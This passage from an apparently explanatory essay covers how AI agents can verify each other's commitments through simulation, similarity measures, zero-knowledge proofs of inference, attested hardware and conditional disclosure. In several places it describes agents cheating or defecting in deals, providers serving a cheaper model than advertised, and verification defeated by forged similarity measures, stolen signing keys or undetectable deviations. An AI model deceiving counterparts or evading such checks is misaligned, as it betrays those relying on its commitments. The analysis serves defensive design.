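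In other games, the number of simulations matters. Suppose a sender can keep $3 or send it to a receiver, who gets $6. The receiver then either returns $4 and keeps $2 or keeps everything. If the sender simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver returns the $4, a receiver that cheats a quarter of the time averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would earn honestly. If the sender simulates twice and sends the money only if the simulated receiver returns the $4 both times, the same receiver averages about $1.69, and no rate of cheating earns more than honesty. In the investment example, Bob's robot could steal up to 17% of the time because Alice lent whenever she expected not to lose. A sender whose program refuses after any unfair simulation doesn't have this weakness.

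### Showing similarity instead of code

A neural network that reads another network's weights needs an input at least as large as itself, but most successful models are far larger than their inputs. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues replace the weights with one number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator could supply this number, or the agents might infer it if they know their owners used the same code.

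In the simplest version, each owner picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The paper's example adds 1 to each of the standard payoffs, which doesn't change the incentives.

If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose the first owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so the first agent cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The second agent still has a threshold of 1 and cooperates 90% of the time. The first agent earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 instead of 2. Lowering its threshold makes the first agent look different from the second, which then defects more often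 too.

Similarity can also limit what a readable agent loses in bargaining. In open program games, such an agent can end up with 0.5 while its rival earns 2.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. Their proof assumes that the similarity measure treats both players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its exact copy does, and that an agent can look as different as possible whatever move it makes. If the measure breaks these conditions, unequal payoffs are possible.

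A trustworthy measure of the right thing is hard to get. A rival could retrain a cooperative model to defect in one kind of deal, which might barely change its weights or writing style, so the measure has to concern the decision in the deal. The measure is also harder to define when the two sides have different roles, such as buyer and seller.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation paid each player −1 and full defection paid −5. When they trained two randomly initialized networks against each other, all 26 runs ended in or close to mutual defection. When they first pretrained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost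 fully after pretraining but cooperated less as they adapted to each other. Developers who want their agents to cooperate this way may therefore have to train for it deliberately and protect it from later training.

### Proofs supplied by the inspected agent

The inspected side can also do most of the work by supplying a proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a computation took place as specified without revealing its secret inputs. For a language model, it works as follows:

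1. The owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which ties the owner to those weights without revealing them.
2. The model produces an answer.
3. The owner computes a proof that the weights behind the fingerprint, given this input, produce this answer.
4. The reader checks the proof against the fingerprint.

Such proofs can expose a provider that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026), but they are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the existing system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.

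The same paper proposes a much faster method. The owner commits to a record of all the model's intermediate values, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network for the reader to check. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The method also gives less assurance, because the reader examines only part of the computation, and less secrecy, because the reader sees some of the weights.

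*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately, so many machines can work at once, and its proofs take about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how a developer trained a model, took 41 to 59 seconds to prove one pass over 512 tokens in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and 130.6 seconds at 13 billion. Proving time grew only 8.3 times while the number of parameters grew 104 times. In the smaller models, the softmax step, which turns attention scores into proportions, took 56–64% of the time, so eliminating it would make the whole proof at most about 2.8 times faster.

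If suitable hardware rented for $3 an hour, 388 seconds of proving would cost about 32 cents. That is negligible for a contract worth thousands of dollars but prohibitive for an agent buying information at a few cents a time.

A proof of inference shows which model produced an output, but not that the model's owner will keep a promise in that output. A counterpart would learn more from a proof about the commitment layer, such as a proof that a hidden program returns "cooperate" when given the counterpart's program. This proof could keep the owner's price limit secret, so the owner would lose less in bargaining. It should also need far less computation than a proof about billions of weights. The layer must still control the payment, because otherwise the owner could prove a commitment and then break it.

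### Attested hardware

Secure hardware can show which program is running without a mathematical proof of every step. The chip loads the program into protected memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter, computes the program's fingerprint, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already verified. This process, called attestation, addresses the risk that an owner shows DUPOC one program and runs another.

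The hardware's protection slows language models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that it reduced throughput, the amount of text a model processes per second, by 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and that the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they got that result only with careful configuration. With standard software, the loss was 30–40%.

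| Method | Extra work for the inspected side | Work for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM, 7 billion parameters) | 388 seconds per inference | 2.36 seconds |
| Check of one path (same model) | Milliseconds per inference | About 12 milliseconds |
| Attested H100 | 4–8% of throughput | Checking a signature |
| Attested B200, well configured | 1–3% of throughput | Checking a signature |

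Most of the overhead comes from moving data in and out of protected memory. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests in which attestation itself added no inference overhead to a machine that already had the protection switched on. Some workloads have more overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes earlier work in which switching between models took longer with the protection on, which would affect a service that runs many different agents on the same chip.

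The counterpart has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. It also needs to know something about the software behind the fingerprint. If that software is a language model that nobody understands, the counterpart learns only which agent is running. It learns much more from an attested commitment layer, because someone has already proved what the layer does.

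### Disclosure that depends on the other side

Revealing private information may make a deal possible, but it may also expose an agent to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war over a territory. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts or fights. The second country knows whether its army is strong and which of two places is its weak point. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point.

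Suppose the first country would gain 0.2 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 0.3 from an attack on the wrong place. Attacking at random would lose it 0.05 on average, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would show it the right place, and it could then attack and gain 0.2. A strong second country therefore refuses the inspectors. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it offers too little, and they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

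In simpler cases, being able to disclose information verifiably is enough, because strong parties reveal their strength and others learn to treat silence as a sign of weakness. It isn't enough here because disclosure also reveals the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each party's program disclose its information only if the other's program does the same and commits to the agreed outcome. They prove that such programs can sustain any outcome the parties could reach with full information, provided that each party expects at least as much as it could secure against opponents who punish it and keep their own information secret. These outcomes include all the efficient ones.

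Their practical version extends Oesterheld's program. Each program decides both whether to disclose and how to act:

1. With a small probability, the program discloses outright. A shared random signal makes all copies do so together.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other programs. It discloses to those that disclose in return and either follow the agreement or punish somebody who broke it.
3. If every program discloses and follows the agreement, the program follows it too. If not, it almost always punishes the one that deviated.

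The outright disclosures prevent an endless loop but leave the program slightly exploitable. A player that deviates gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. With u = 3, that is about 0.32 at ε = 0.05 and 0.06 at ε = 0.01. But a smaller ε also means more levels of runs. The runs are certain to stop only when the shared signal falls below ε at two successive levels, which takes (1 + ε)/ε² levels on average, or 420 at ε = 0.05 and 10,100 at ε = 0.01. Storing results could stop the number of runs from multiplying at every level, but protecting against exploitation would still take many runs.

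Conditional disclosure reduces the bargaining disadvantage of being legible, since a rival that won't commit learns almost nothing. But the program's own code must not reveal the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the private data, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything another agent withheld. The commitment also has to last as long as the information remains useful, because a promise that covers only the division of territory wouldn't protect a disclosed weak point from a later attack.

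### Constraints on cheap legibility

Verifying only the policy an agent uses for a deal is usually better than making the whole agent readable. At 100 tasks per bargain, the agent's payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation offsets a loss of at most 0.02 per task, so whole-agent designs such as weight-sparse networks are rarely worthwhile. Commitment layers, simulation and similarity don't affect the agent's other work. Checking only the relevant policy also lets the agent avoid revealing everything it values.

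**Deviations need to be detectable.** Under the standard payoffs, an honest agent that gives up c of its payoff to be legible does better than a defector only if readers mistakenly cooperate with the defector less than (2 − c)/3 of the time. When c is zero, the limit is 2/3, the same as for ε. Readers may make this mistake outright, or because of a forged similarity measure, a stolen hardware key or an action outside the layer. If players can always deviate undetectably, mutual defection is the only possible outcome under the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues.

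Legibility designs should make reading easy, even if that makes showing harder. In Rtischev's mixed population, the share of opaque agents equals the cost of reading and doesn't depend on the cost of showing. A proof that takes its owner six minutes to produce and a reader two seconds to check may support more honest agents than a method that divides the same work equally. Simulation puts the work on the reader, who has to run the other program many times. A proof about a layer's general policy can serve every reader, unlike a proof about a single answer.

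One design is for agents to agree on a common format. In his note on compatibility, Oesterheld shows that Grounded FairBot, DUPOC, CIMCIC and a version of PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. His proofs ignore limits on proof length, so they don't show how much computation a real pair of agents would need.

Even compatible designs need suitable settings. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove are likely enough to defect against an unconditional defector. Grounded FairBot defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot that requires a probability of at least 90% will cooperate with Grounded FairBot, but one that requires 99% will defect. Agents also have to agree on a target outcome, because two programs that insist on different splits may punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton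 doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate, so competing developers would need to agree on shared formats before their agents meet.
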